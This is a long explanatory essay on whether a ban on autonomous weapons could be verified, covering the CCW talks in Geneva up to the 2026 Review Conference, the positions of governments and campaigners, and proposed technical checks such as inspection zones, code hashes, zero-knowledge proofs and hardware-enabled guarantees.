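# The software verifiability objection to banning autonomous weapons

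## Why a ban on autonomous weapons is hard to verify

The software verifiability objection holds that states could hardly check whether others were complying with a ban on autonomous weapons, because autonomy lies in software, which is invisible from outside and quick to change. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Both supporters and opponents of a ban accept much of the objection's premise.

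An armed drone could have two settings that use the same airframe, camera, radio and warhead. In the first, the drone sends video to a distant operator, who picks a target and gives the command to fire. In the second, the program on board compares the camera image with a description of a target and fires if they match. The first setting makes the drone a remotely operated weapon, an uncrewed weapon whose attacks a person commands one by one. Specialists call that person a human "in the loop". The second makes it an autonomous weapon, even if a supervisor watches and can call off an attack. Such a supervisor, who has no part in choosing the target, is "on the loop".

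The Turkish company STM sells a drone close to this one, the Kargu, which carries a 1.1-kilogram warhead and, according to the World Economic Forum (2022), has a claimed "autonomous hit" capability. A United Nations report of March 2021 alleged that a Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that the head of Turkey's defence industries afterwards denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology. The drone's outward appearance could not settle the dispute over how it had operated on the day.

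States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) identifies the US Defense Department's 2023 definition as the most commonly cited. That definition covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets" with no further step by an operator. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes a newer definition, which covers machines that can do so "without contemporaneous human input". Read literally, the word "can" in a treaty would cover the two-setting drone even if nobody ever selected its second setting, and an inspector would then have to establish that the setting does not exist.

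In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. Mittelsteadt (2021) warns in *AI Verification* that computer scientists use the same word for a different task, checking that a program behaves as expected. He also quotes the usual standard for adequate verification, set out by Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Nitze held that if the other side breaks the treaty "in any militarily significant way", the violation must be detected in time to respond effectively and deny the violator the benefit. The Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996) includes a speech in which Senator Claiborne Pell applied much the same standard to the treaty banning chemical weapons. It also records the top US general's view that "no treaty is 100 percent verifiable". By Nitze's test,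 the objection holds only if a militarily significant violation could stay hidden until it was too late to respond, so the chance that one drone might slip past inspectors is not enough.

### The argument step by step

1. The hardware is the same. A remotely operated drone already carries the camera, computer and warhead that an autonomous attack needs, and its software may do most of the work too. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered weapons that find, track, identify and rank targets and then wait for a person's "go". Removing the wait, they wrote, might take no more than a software switch.

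2. The difference is code, and code does not show. An observer may see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses their data, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, a long-time supporter of a ban, described lethal autonomy in Communications of the ACM's *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* as a set of features that designers can add to many weapon systems, if not all.

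3. States will not open their weapon code, and inspectors may be unable to read it. A rival who studies the code may learn how to defeat the weapon. Access might not help much anyway: Mittelsteadt notes that machine learning produces software that even talented engineers cannot decipher, and Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that an owner could obscure or encrypt the code on purpose.

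4. The owner can replace a compliant version after the inspectors leave. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, supposes that a state does allow an inspection and that the control program passes. The state could still upload a version with autonomous attack soon afterwards.

5. Cheating could pay. Remote control costs seconds of transmission delay and perhaps minutes of human thought, whereas an autonomous weapon could react in a fraction of a second. Altmann thinks this matters little against a much weaker enemy. Between equals, the delay could cost a side its target, or its own weapons before they fire.

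6. States that need assurance will therefore not hold back. The fear that a treaty partner has secretly kept the weapon gives even an honest state a motive to keep it too. Scharre and Lamberth find the same pattern across the history of arms control: in wartime, fear of reprisal restrains armies more than fear of condemnation, and restraint that depends on reciprocity needs some way of seeing what the other side does.

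The claims about identical hardware, hidden or unreadable code, and easy replacement are technical. Engineers could in principle make them false, for instance by building a weapon whose software its owner cannot change unnoticed. The claims that states will refuse inspectors and will not restrain themselves without proof are political, and could stop being true without any new technology. Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before, as under the chemical weapons treaty, and Scharre and Lamberth allow that they might do so again if the benefit seemed worth the exposure. How much a state would gain by cheating depends partly on how well the weapons work, which is a technical matter, and partly on whom it expects to fight.

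The strongest reason a ban is hard to verify is that software can be replaced after an inspection. Even if every government opened its weapon code and inspectors could read all of it, they would learn only what a drone was running on the day of the visit. Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that until states can deal with fast updates after an inspection, intrusive inspections "will remain a weak solution", however willing the states are.

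### What earlier inspectors could see

Arms control developed around large objects. Pell told the Senate that monitors of the nuclear treaties could count silos, submarines and the missiles on them, and that bombers were visible on airfields. Kallenborn says autonomy lacks big, obvious indicators like the cascades of centrifuges a state needs to enrich uranium for a bomb.

The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from the outside, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned only the SS-20. The two carried different warheads, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they emitted. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this detector, which took a physical measurement that any trained expert could repeat, with the tools available for AI. The nearest counterpart for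 a neural network is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's components do, but in their judgement it cannot yet supply evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

Armed drones are easy to recognise because they have bomb bays, guns, or hard points, the mounts under the wings and fuselage that hold weapons. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would therefore be the easiest to verify. Altmann says he would prefer such a ban for that reason, but he considers it too late because he counts around 40 countries that already own armed drones. The proposed treaty would instead permit remote control and forbid autonomy, and much of the verification problem arises because that difference lies in the software.

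Chemical weapons are a closer parallel than missiles. Pell conceded that a state or a terrorist group could make them with simple equipment in a small space, and that no CIA director could promise to catch every case. He still supported the treaty, and William Perry, then defense secretary, was confident of detecting large-scale production, filling and stockpiling. A chemical arsenal big enough to affect a war has to be made in a plant and stored. An autonomous arsenal might not need a new stockpile, because the state could already own the drones legally and a ban would cover only the software that makes them autonomous. Scharre and Lamberth stress that a state can push out an update quickly and at scale, far more easily than it can build more missiles or enrichment plants. Under Nitze's test, a violation must be detected in time to respond. Building missiles gives the other side some warning,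 but a state with software already written and tested could break the ban and gain the advantage in the time an update takes.

### Agreement on the premise

Gubrud and Altmann want a ban, and wrote their paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who campaign for one. But they called it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and thought states would find the attempt far too intrusive. They also saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons officially under human control. Altmann repeated the judgement in 2024.

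In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, declined to support a global ban. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, describes arms control of AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable". The Commission expected that binding limits would need effective verification, and it urged the Defense and Energy Departments to develop technology that could reassure other countries about a weapon without revealing sensitive details of how it operates.

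The draft report's case against a ban rested on distrust of other governments as well as on technology. It predicted that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", according to Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban*. Better inspection tools would address that concern only if governments faced consequences for being caught.

The Commission was more willing to accept unverifiable commitments on nuclear weapons. It recommended that the United States seek pledges from Russia and China that only humans will authorise a nuclear launch. It admitted that nobody could verify such pledges, but argued that they could still be stabilising, since a country that trusts its rivals not to automate has less reason to automate its own forces. The temptation to cheat is weaker with nuclear pledges, though, because few governments would see much to gain from letting a machine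 authorise a launch, whereas a faster drone might win an engagement. The sixth step of the argument is therefore strongest where speed decides the outcome, and weaker where a state has its own reasons to keep a person in charge.

### Hidden capability and visible programmes

The objection establishes that a state could hide an autonomous capability before anyone uses it, but some uses might still be detected. Gubrud (2014) grants that verifying a ban on autonomous weapons "as such" may be impractical, but thinks inspectors could check after an attack whether a person had ordered it.

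Gubrud and Altmann also argued that violations might be detected before any attack. Writing the switch may be easy, but making a weapon that fights well once switched to autonomous control is harder. They argued that militarily potent autonomous weapons would probably need long development and many trials under full autonomous control, and that a state would struggle to conceal activity on that scale. A year later they added that national intelligence services should be able to detect any programme big enough to pose a strategic threat. This reply fits Nitze's test well because it implies that a programme small enough to escape detection would not pose such a threat.

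It assumes that useful autonomy takes a large effort, and that this effort looks different from permitted work. Both assumptions were more plausible in 2013. In 2025, Kallenborn wrote that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists had built autonomous paintball turrets at home. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, concludes that the spread of autonomous weapons is impossible to monitor because they are developed from civilian AI. NSCAI had already treated makeshift weapons built from commercial parts as a special problem, to be handled more through intelligence sharing and police work than through regulation.

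Developing permitted weapons has also become more like developing forbidden ones. Kallenborn describes drones that use machine vision to guide themselves over the last stretch of an attack, some with specialised AI chips, while a person still chooses the target. A ban that allowed remotely operated weapons could well allow these. Their trials would test much of what an autonomous version needs, and an observer at the test range might be unable to tell which version was flying. Testing also happens outside test ranges. UN News (2025) cited evidence that armies were already using AI-enabled targeting systems on the battlefield.

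Outsiders do not agree on whether autonomous weapons are in use. Altmann wrote in 2024 that, apart from systems for close-in defence, weapons that search an area for their own targets did not yet exist, although early models might have been used in Libya and Ukraine. GIGA describes autonomous weapons as deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the risks had intensified, but had not confirmed any use in battle, according to PBS News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Differing definitions probably explain some of this disagreement, but there would probably be less of it if large programmes were as easy to spot as Gubrud and Altmann hoped.

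Their reply is still mostly convincing for the weapons that worried them most, such as swarms that attack an enemy's major weapon systems. A paintball turret is poor evidence that a state could field a coordinated swarm without extensive trials. The reply is much weaker for large numbers of cheap drones. According to Kallenborn, Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones. If a state developed a crude autonomous mode during lawful work and loaded it onto even a tenth of such a fleet, it would field 100,000 autonomous weapons, which together could be militarily significant even if no single drone was.

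## The objection in the Geneva talks and the answers of ban supporters

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, counts five protocols so far, including one on blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that join it, but the convention's 128 parties work by consensus, so a single government can block a new one. A government that thinks a ban is unverifiable can therefore stop it without persuading any others, and so can a government that opposes the ban for other reasons but cites verification because that reason sounds better.

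The parties first discussed autonomous weapons at informal experts' meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party, at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016. The GGE has dealt with the subject since 2017.

### Doubts at the first meetings

During the first experts' meeting, in spring 2014, Gubrud and Altmann reported that participants had begun to question whether anyone could verify a ban, but did not say which delegations. The common remark was that inspectors would have to examine software as well as hardware, and that nations would never let them. Gubrud added that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator is presumably meant to act alone, but a vehicle with a link may be able to act alone too, so inspecting hardware can settle only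 the first case. He wanted to answer the doubt before the claim that a ban would be nice but unverifiable became "a persistent canard".

His answer was to change what states would have to prove. They would still declare autonomous weapons banned, with exceptions such as defence against incoming munitions, but verification would focus on meaningful human control, which requires that a person have enough information, time and power to decide whether to use force. A state would have to show that a person had controlled a particular attack, for which Gubrud and Altmann proposed sealed records, but not that its weapons lacked an autonomous mode. The verifiable part of the treaty would therefore be a use-based rule, which governs how a weapon may be used regardless of its capabilities.

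The phrase spread quickly, but states did not agree on what it meant. Wallach, who testified at the 2016 meeting, wrote in Communications of the ACM that nearly all states had adopted it. Some took it to mean that a person decides each attack as it happens. Others thought it was enough for a commander to specify the kill order before sending the weapon out. Under the second reading, an autonomous attack counts as controlled, so an investigator would find no violation. Wallach reported that the British delegation insisted that autonomy implied nearly human capabilities and that anything less was merely automated. By that definition, a drone that matches camera images to a target description and fires would not be autonomous. States cannot design a check until they settle these differences, which may be one reason the talks spent far more time on definitions than on inspectors.

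### The US State Department's argument

Ford (2020) gave a detailed government statement of the objection outside the GGE in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, part of a State Department paper series, while he was the assistant secretary responsible for nonproliferation. He allowed that inspectors might recognise a weapon as autonomous if its maker had physically sealed its controls off from the outside world, since no person could command it. He argued that inspectors would have to understand a weapon's software fully if it had a two-way link.

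Ford then discussed a proposal he had heard in person for states to declare the source code of all their weapons to an international authority, modelled on the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. The authority's computer scientists would certify whether each weapon could kill autonomously. Ford thought this "entirely unworkable", partly because states would keep their code secret or change it after approval, and partly because the authority might fail to protect the code from theft and sabotage.

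Ford also argues that a state could leave the weapon's code as declared and use a second computer, at the other end of the link, to answer the weapon's requests for permission to fire. The weapon would pass any inspection because it does wait for permission. The autonomy would be in the ground station or a distant data centre. This argument goes beyond the general objection, because even a perfect check of the weapon's software, with no possibility of later changes, would not prove that a person makes the decision. Inspectors would also need evidence about the other end of the link.

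Ford also considered a ban with no verification. He expected scrupulous governments to obey it, as the United States obeys the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a verification protocol. He expected others to ignore it or stay out, so that democracies would disarm while authoritarian states did not. He cited Russia and Syria, which had kept and used chemical weapons despite belonging to the Chemical Weapons Convention. But that treaty has inspections, so the example is better evidence that some governments cheat despite inspections than that a ban on autonomous weapons would fail without them. The Biological Weapons Convention also counts against making verification a condition of any ban, since the United States accepted that treaty without verification.

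### Verification in the draft text of 2024 to 2026

In 2023 the parties gave the GGE a new task, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Dutch ambassador, quotes the sentence in full and calls it a "carefully crafted formula". The parties also told the GGE to take existing CCW protocols as examples and to bring in legal, military and technological expertise, but their decision did not mention verification.

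The Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it from session to session. By September 2025, 42 countries had declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and the number later passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript.

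The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) summarises the agreed elements. States should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation. They should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily. Each state would apply these measures to its own weapons, and none of the measures would let another state check that it had done so.

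The elements' description of an autonomous weapon would also be hard for a verifier to apply. It excludes attacks in which the person planning or conducting them determines the specific target and the timing. To decide whether an attack falls under the rules, an investigator would have to find out what a person had decided and when, and probably couldn't learn this from the weapon or the damage.

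A traceability requirement would have helped with verification. A state that must be able to trace how a weapon came to strike a target has to keep some record, which an investigator could later ask for. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that some participants at a January 2026 consultation complained that the draft lacked language on traceability, predictability and reliability that states had agreed earlier.

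The lack of inspection measures may be because states had not yet agreed what to forbid, rather than because they had given up on verification. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes growing support for a two-tier structure. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war, and the second would limit the use of all the others. States still disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier. According to 日本時事新聞, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, complained that the GGE had confirmed general principles without agreeing on prohibitions or restrictions. The tiers would also need different checks. Limits on use concern what a state did in an operation, whereas the first tier requires a judgement about what the weapon can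 do, which outsiders cannot make according to the software objection.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would follow the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending in a draft protocol. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer suggested a compromise with a 2028 deadline (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

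On 29 October, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority, 163 states voted for a resolution urging the CCW parties to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine that abstained. In Geneva, nearly 100 countries spoke for a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), but the United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian, attributes the talks' failure to Russia.

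The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker mandate for the GGE "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, welcomed it as a significant step because states would now start writing rules on how these weapons may be used. According to 日本時事新聞, the final document leaves the instrument's legal nature open. The GGE will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when it will recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Until then it will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs further development. A proposal on verification could fit under implementation, but any state could keep it out of the text because the GGE works by consensus.

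### A reason or a pretext

Altmann judged in 2024 that the verifiability objection was not yet prominent in the debate. He also pointed out that governments had used alleged unverifiability as a pretext in earlier arms control.

His first judgement still looks right. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article in the Red Cross's law review, attributes the CCW's difficulty in regulating autonomy to the need for new diplomatic language and to a military value that states are reluctant to give up. According to 日本時事新聞, the US working paper of November 2026 argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. None of these arguments depends on whether a ban can be verified. The votes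 of Russia, Israel and China show their positions in October 2026 but not their reasons, so they are not evidence that any of these states holds the verifiability objection.

The charge of pretext is harder to prove. If verification were the main obstacle, a workable method of inspection ought to change a government's position. It would probably not have changed Ford's, because he also doubted that anyone could define the weapons well enough to ban them, and he thought autonomous attacks could be defensible in some settings, such as a tank battle in a desert. He preferred that each state review the legality of its own new weapons, but other governments would also have to take those reviews on trust. In 2016 Wallach noticed a similar gap between what the large military powers said and what they wanted. The United States and others said publicly that they would support a ban if the member states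 wanted one, though the consensus rule let any of them block it. Behind the scenes they made clear that they did not want a ban.

Still, a government can sincerely hold several reasons for opposing a ban. Ford's fear that a ban would restrain only honest states is a coherent reason to refuse a treaty but accept guidelines, because guidelines are easier to abandon if a rival cheats. The US commission's call in 2021 for research into reassuring other countries would also be odd if unverifiability were only an excuse. The evidence suggests that verification is a real concern in Washington but not the decisive one. Solving it would remove one argument against a ban but might not persuade opponents to accept one.

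### What campaigners propose

In 2016, Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published a long case for a ban with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. They answered 16 contentions by critics and concluded that only an absolute ban on developing, producing and using the weapons would deal with all their dangers. One contention that bears on verification was that autonomous weapons could be allowed only where civilians were unlikely to be present, such as in deserts or under the sea. Human Rights Watch replied that armies rarely keep to such narrow uses once they have a weapon. It said defenders of cluster munitions had made the same case, and armed forces then used those weapons widely in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

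This is a serious difficulty for Gubrud's answer. A rule on use may be easier to verify, but it leaves the capability in place, and a commander who is losing may be tempted to use it. A ban on the capability would remove that temptation if states obeyed it, but outsiders would be much less able to tell whether they did.

*Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2020 briefing by Docherty of Human Rights Watch, describes the campaign's proposed treaty. It would contain a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. This obligation would cover conduct, so that it also applied to technologies nobody has foreseen. The treaty would also ban some weapons outright, including all those that select people as targets, and regulate the use of the rest. Docherty argues that clear prohibitions "make monitoring and enforcement easier" and create a strong stigma,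 and that a treaty would influence armed groups and states that had not joined.

A clear rule helps once the facts are known. Under a total ban, any confirmed use is a violation, so nobody has to argue about whether the area was empty enough or the target was permitted. But the rule does not help an investigator confirm that the attack was autonomous, and this is the step that those who raise the software objection say will fail.

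Docherty asks for reporting requirements, cooperative compliance mechanisms, "rigorous verification measures" and national laws with criminal penalties. But she does not say what the verification measures would be, and compliance with parts of the treaty would be very hard to inspect. The treaty would ban research directed at technology that could be used only in fully autonomous weapons, or that a state explicitly intended for them. Almost nothing in an armed drone meets the first description, since cameras, processors and recognition software all have permitted uses. The second depends on a state's intentions, which an inspector is unlikely to be able to establish by visiting a laboratory. An engineer who knows what the work is for and could go to prison for it might be a better source of evidence, so the criminal penalties may help verification more than the clause on verification measures.

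In 2020 Docherty doubted that the CCW would produce a protocol, because a few military powers were using the consensus rule to block one. She suggested negotiating in the General Assembly or through an independent process like the one that produced the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Shortly before the 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could include stronger inspections, since opponents could not veto them, but inspectors would have no access to states that did not join. Japan told the United Nations in 2024 that effective rules needed the participation of all the states concerned, including those with advanced technology. The campaign has to argue that stigma would restrain these states even if they did not join,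 and it relies on earlier bans as evidence.

### Earlier bans without inspections

States banned expanding bullets in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1995, and neither ban has inspectors. The laser protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite it because states adopted it before anyone had used the weapon in war. States negotiated the mine ban outside the CCW after failing to agree on one there, and it had 162 parties when Wallach wrote. He explains that such treaties rely on the Red Cross and other civil society groups to watch for violations and shame the violators. He expects a ban on autonomous weapons to work the same way.

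Wallach nevertheless thinks the comparison fails. The use of a blinding laser or a mine is easy to prove afterwards, because victims have characteristic injuries and mines stay in the ground. But a state that uses autonomy is likely to hide it, and a missile does the same damage whether a person or a program chose the target. The damage alone therefore could not settle the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya.

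The older bans could therefore be verified to some extent. They had no inspections before a war, but the war produced evidence that both sides and the Red Cross could see. This meets Scharre and Lamberth's condition for restraint between enemies, that each must have some way to observe what the other does. The precedents show that a ban can work without inspectors when violations leave traces, but they give much less support to a ban whose violations may leave none.

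Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatise. Wallach observes that, unlike most banned weapons, they have some uses that people consider morally acceptable or even obligatory, because a machine can replace a soldier who might die. A government accused of using one can say that it was protecting its troops, a defence that would sound weak for a weapon designed to blind.

Even so, stigma can still have some effect, because secrecy makes a feature harder to sell and use. A company cannot easily advertise or export a feature that its government denies having, and an army that trains thousands of operators to use it has to trust all of them to keep quiet. The maker of the Kargu openly promoted its "autonomous hit" capability. A widely accepted ban could end such marketing and slow the spread of the weapons to smaller armies and armed groups. Docherty gives slowing this spread as one purpose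 of banning production. A ban would do less to reassure two well-armed rivals, since each would worry about an update that the other had written for its own forces and never meant to sell.

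## Checking the weapon: code, chips and visible features

A common objection to inspecting weapon software is that inspectors would have to see all of it, since a program that fires the weapon could be hidden in any part they had not examined. Mittelsteadt disagreed in 2021, arguing that a drone is a collection of subsystems, each with its own programs, and that a treaty requiring a human decision for every attack concerns only the few subsystems that release the weapon. If inspectors could confirm that no artificial intelligence can command those subsystems, the owner could keep the rest closed to them.

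### Inspecting the weapon release

Mittelsteadt's example is a military drone that must not use force without a human in the loop. The parties agree which subsystem releases the weapon and make it a "verification zone", where inspectors may examine the code and wiring. Fuel management, the operating system and anything else the owner wants to keep secret go into "quarantine zones". Inspectors never look inside these zones, and they presume that each contains AI.

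The inspectors check the release subsystem for AI and then trace every input that can reach it. If one of those inputs comes from the flight computer, which is in a quarantine zone, the drone fails. It fails even if the flight computer has never sent a command to fire, because the inspectors cannot rule out that a program inside it could send one. The drone passes if the only input comes from the receiver for the operator's commands, and the receiver is also open to inspection and contains no AI.

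Complete separation would be impractical for many weapons, because the release subsystem may need data such as the target's coordinates. Mittelsteadt therefore puts a checkpoint at the edge of the verification zone, a short program that authenticates the source of each instruction and blocks any the source isn't authorized to give. A navigation AI may send coordinates, but the checkpoint accepts "fire" only from a human source. Inspectors could probably understand such a program because it does so little, and the owner could keep military secrets out of it.

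This is a good answer to the complaint that weapon code is too secret and too complicated to inspect, but it would require new weapons. Mittelsteadt concedes that the parts of existing systems may be too interconnected to separate, that a checkpoint may slow a weapon down, and that more openness increases the risk of hacking. He expects states to introduce the zones gradually as they replace old systems, and compares this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States was still destroying its stocks more than 20 years after joining.

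The second computer that Ford described would still defeat the check. A checkpoint can confirm that a command came from the operator's station with the right credentials, but not that a person gave it, so the parties would have to open the ground station to inspection too. Even then, an operator who approved every target the AI proposed after a one-second glance would pass the check without exercising meaningful human control.

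The method is also less suited to one-way attack drones. Mittelsteadt's drone releases a weapon, but a one-way drone such as the Kargu attacks by flying into its target, so the program that steers it may make the final choice. A checkpoint could guard the command that arms the warhead, but an operator could give that command at launch and leave the drone to find a target. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the guidance software, which its owners have strong reasons to hide. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research organisation CSIS, an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, so Ukraine encrypts the onboard AI software to keep its lead.

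### Hashes and later changes

An inspector who approves a drone's code needs a way to recognise that code on the next visit without keeping a copy. Mittelsteadt proposes using a hash, a short string of characters that a function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, so the inspector can take the hash away, compute a new one at the next visit and compare the two.

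Arms controllers have considered related methods since before the end of the Cold War. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) reports that Richard Garwin proposed cryptographic commitments in 1990 for NATO and Soviet declarations of their conventional forces in Europe. A commitment prevents a state from changing its declaration later, but does not reveal the declaration's contents.

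A match proves only that the file the inspector has just hashed is the one that passed. The owner could have run another version between visits and restored the approved one in time. A match also doesn't cover a second computer that the inspector did not hash, whether on the drone or at the other end of the link. And the inspector must read the drone's memory independently, since rigged software could return the hash on record instead of its own.

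A mismatch does not prove cheating either, because any repair or improvement to the software changes the hash. CSIS reports that target-recognition software needs continual updates with real battlefield data because the enemy keeps changing its methods of evasion. If inspectors hashed all the software on a drone that uses it, they would find a mismatch on nearly every visit. Hashing only the verification zone, which Mittelsteadt allows, would avoid most of these mismatches, since the zone need not change when the recognition software does.

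To cover the time between visits, Mittelsteadt imagines a device on the drone that hashes the code at intervals and broadcasts the result. He also suggests a sensor that learns the drone's normal electromagnetic emissions and reports unfamiliar ones, a technique that detected malware more than 99 percent of the time in research funded by the US military. Both devices are theoretical. Scharre and Lamberth add that continuous monitoring could be dangerous in a crisis. If a state improved its software just before a conflict, the alert might lead others to conclude that the state had broken the treaty.

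Scharre and Lamberth also mention fixing the approved code in hardware, for example in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Cheating would then mean opening each drone and replacing a part. This would not stop a determined state, but it would slow a change across a whole fleet, and by Nitze's test that delay could be valuable. They treat both ideas as things engineers might develop, so they still judge intrusive inspections to be weak for now.

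### Proof without disclosure

Some newer methods would let a state prove something about its software without showing the software to anyone. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) adapts the technique for auditing AI software under regulations such as the European Union's AI Act. The owner proves a precise statement about the model, and the auditor uses the proof to help decide whether the owner has complied. After weighing the resources required against the assurance gained, the paper recommends the full method for audits on demand, which a challenge inspection under a treaty would closely resemble.

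For a weapon, the statement might be that no input can trigger a release without an authenticated command from the operator. This would probably be much easier to prove for a short checkpoint program than for all the software on a drone. But the proof would apply to the code the state submitted, and inspectors would still need to know that the drone was running that code.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose chips that could supply this link. Each AI chip would have a second processor that produces verifiable reports on what the chip has done, or that enforces rules on what it may do. A state could use such chips to show that its drones require a human in the loop. If the chips only reported, the state could stop the reports and break its commitment at any time. Chips that enforced the requirement would give rivals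 some assurance that the state would keep to it in the future, provided the chips stayed in the drones.

Aarne and Petrie call this use "still quite speculative". They do not know how to stop an owner from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out, or how a rival could confirm that the chip was properly built into the drone without learning too much about the rest of it. The chips would therefore make cheating slower and more laborious, much as read-only memory would, but not impossible.

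Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better technology will necessarily make agreement easier. He begins with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

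Daley argues that monitoring AI could produce a vicious circle. A state fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data, so it provides less. The rival is then less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which make the first state more afraid of spying. Better tools for analysing data can make this worse, because they help the rival discover secrets as well as detect violations. A state must also consider what future tools might extract from data it hands over today.

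His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs, but armed drones raise the same problem. Regular hashes from a fleet would reveal none of its code, but they would show how often the owner updated its drones, and perhaps which ones received a new version first. Drones that broadcast their hashes could also be easier for an enemy to find.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Mittelsteadt's zones already do part of this by separating the weapon release from the secrets around it. A drone built this way might be easier to monitor than a data centre where the same computers do both permitted and secret work. But Daley points out that even with a zero-knowledge proof, a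 government would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

### What the chips reveal

Inspectors could look for AI chips instead of examining the software. AI programs perform many similar calculations at once, and specialised chips do this faster than ordinary processors. Mittelsteadt proposed searching for these chips first, to decide which weapons need a closer look. He cited a McKinsey forecast that within five years one family of specialised chips would make up 70 percent of the chips in AI systems. He conceded that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones, but thought regulators would care little about a weapon too slow to be a real threat.

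Five years later, specialised chips have reached even cheap weapons. In July 2026 a mass-produced Russian Molniya drone crashed in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. It carried a Jetson Orin, a small AI computer made by Nvidia, so an inspector looking for AI chips would have identified it. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that people launched the drone towards a petrol station but its software chose the final target.

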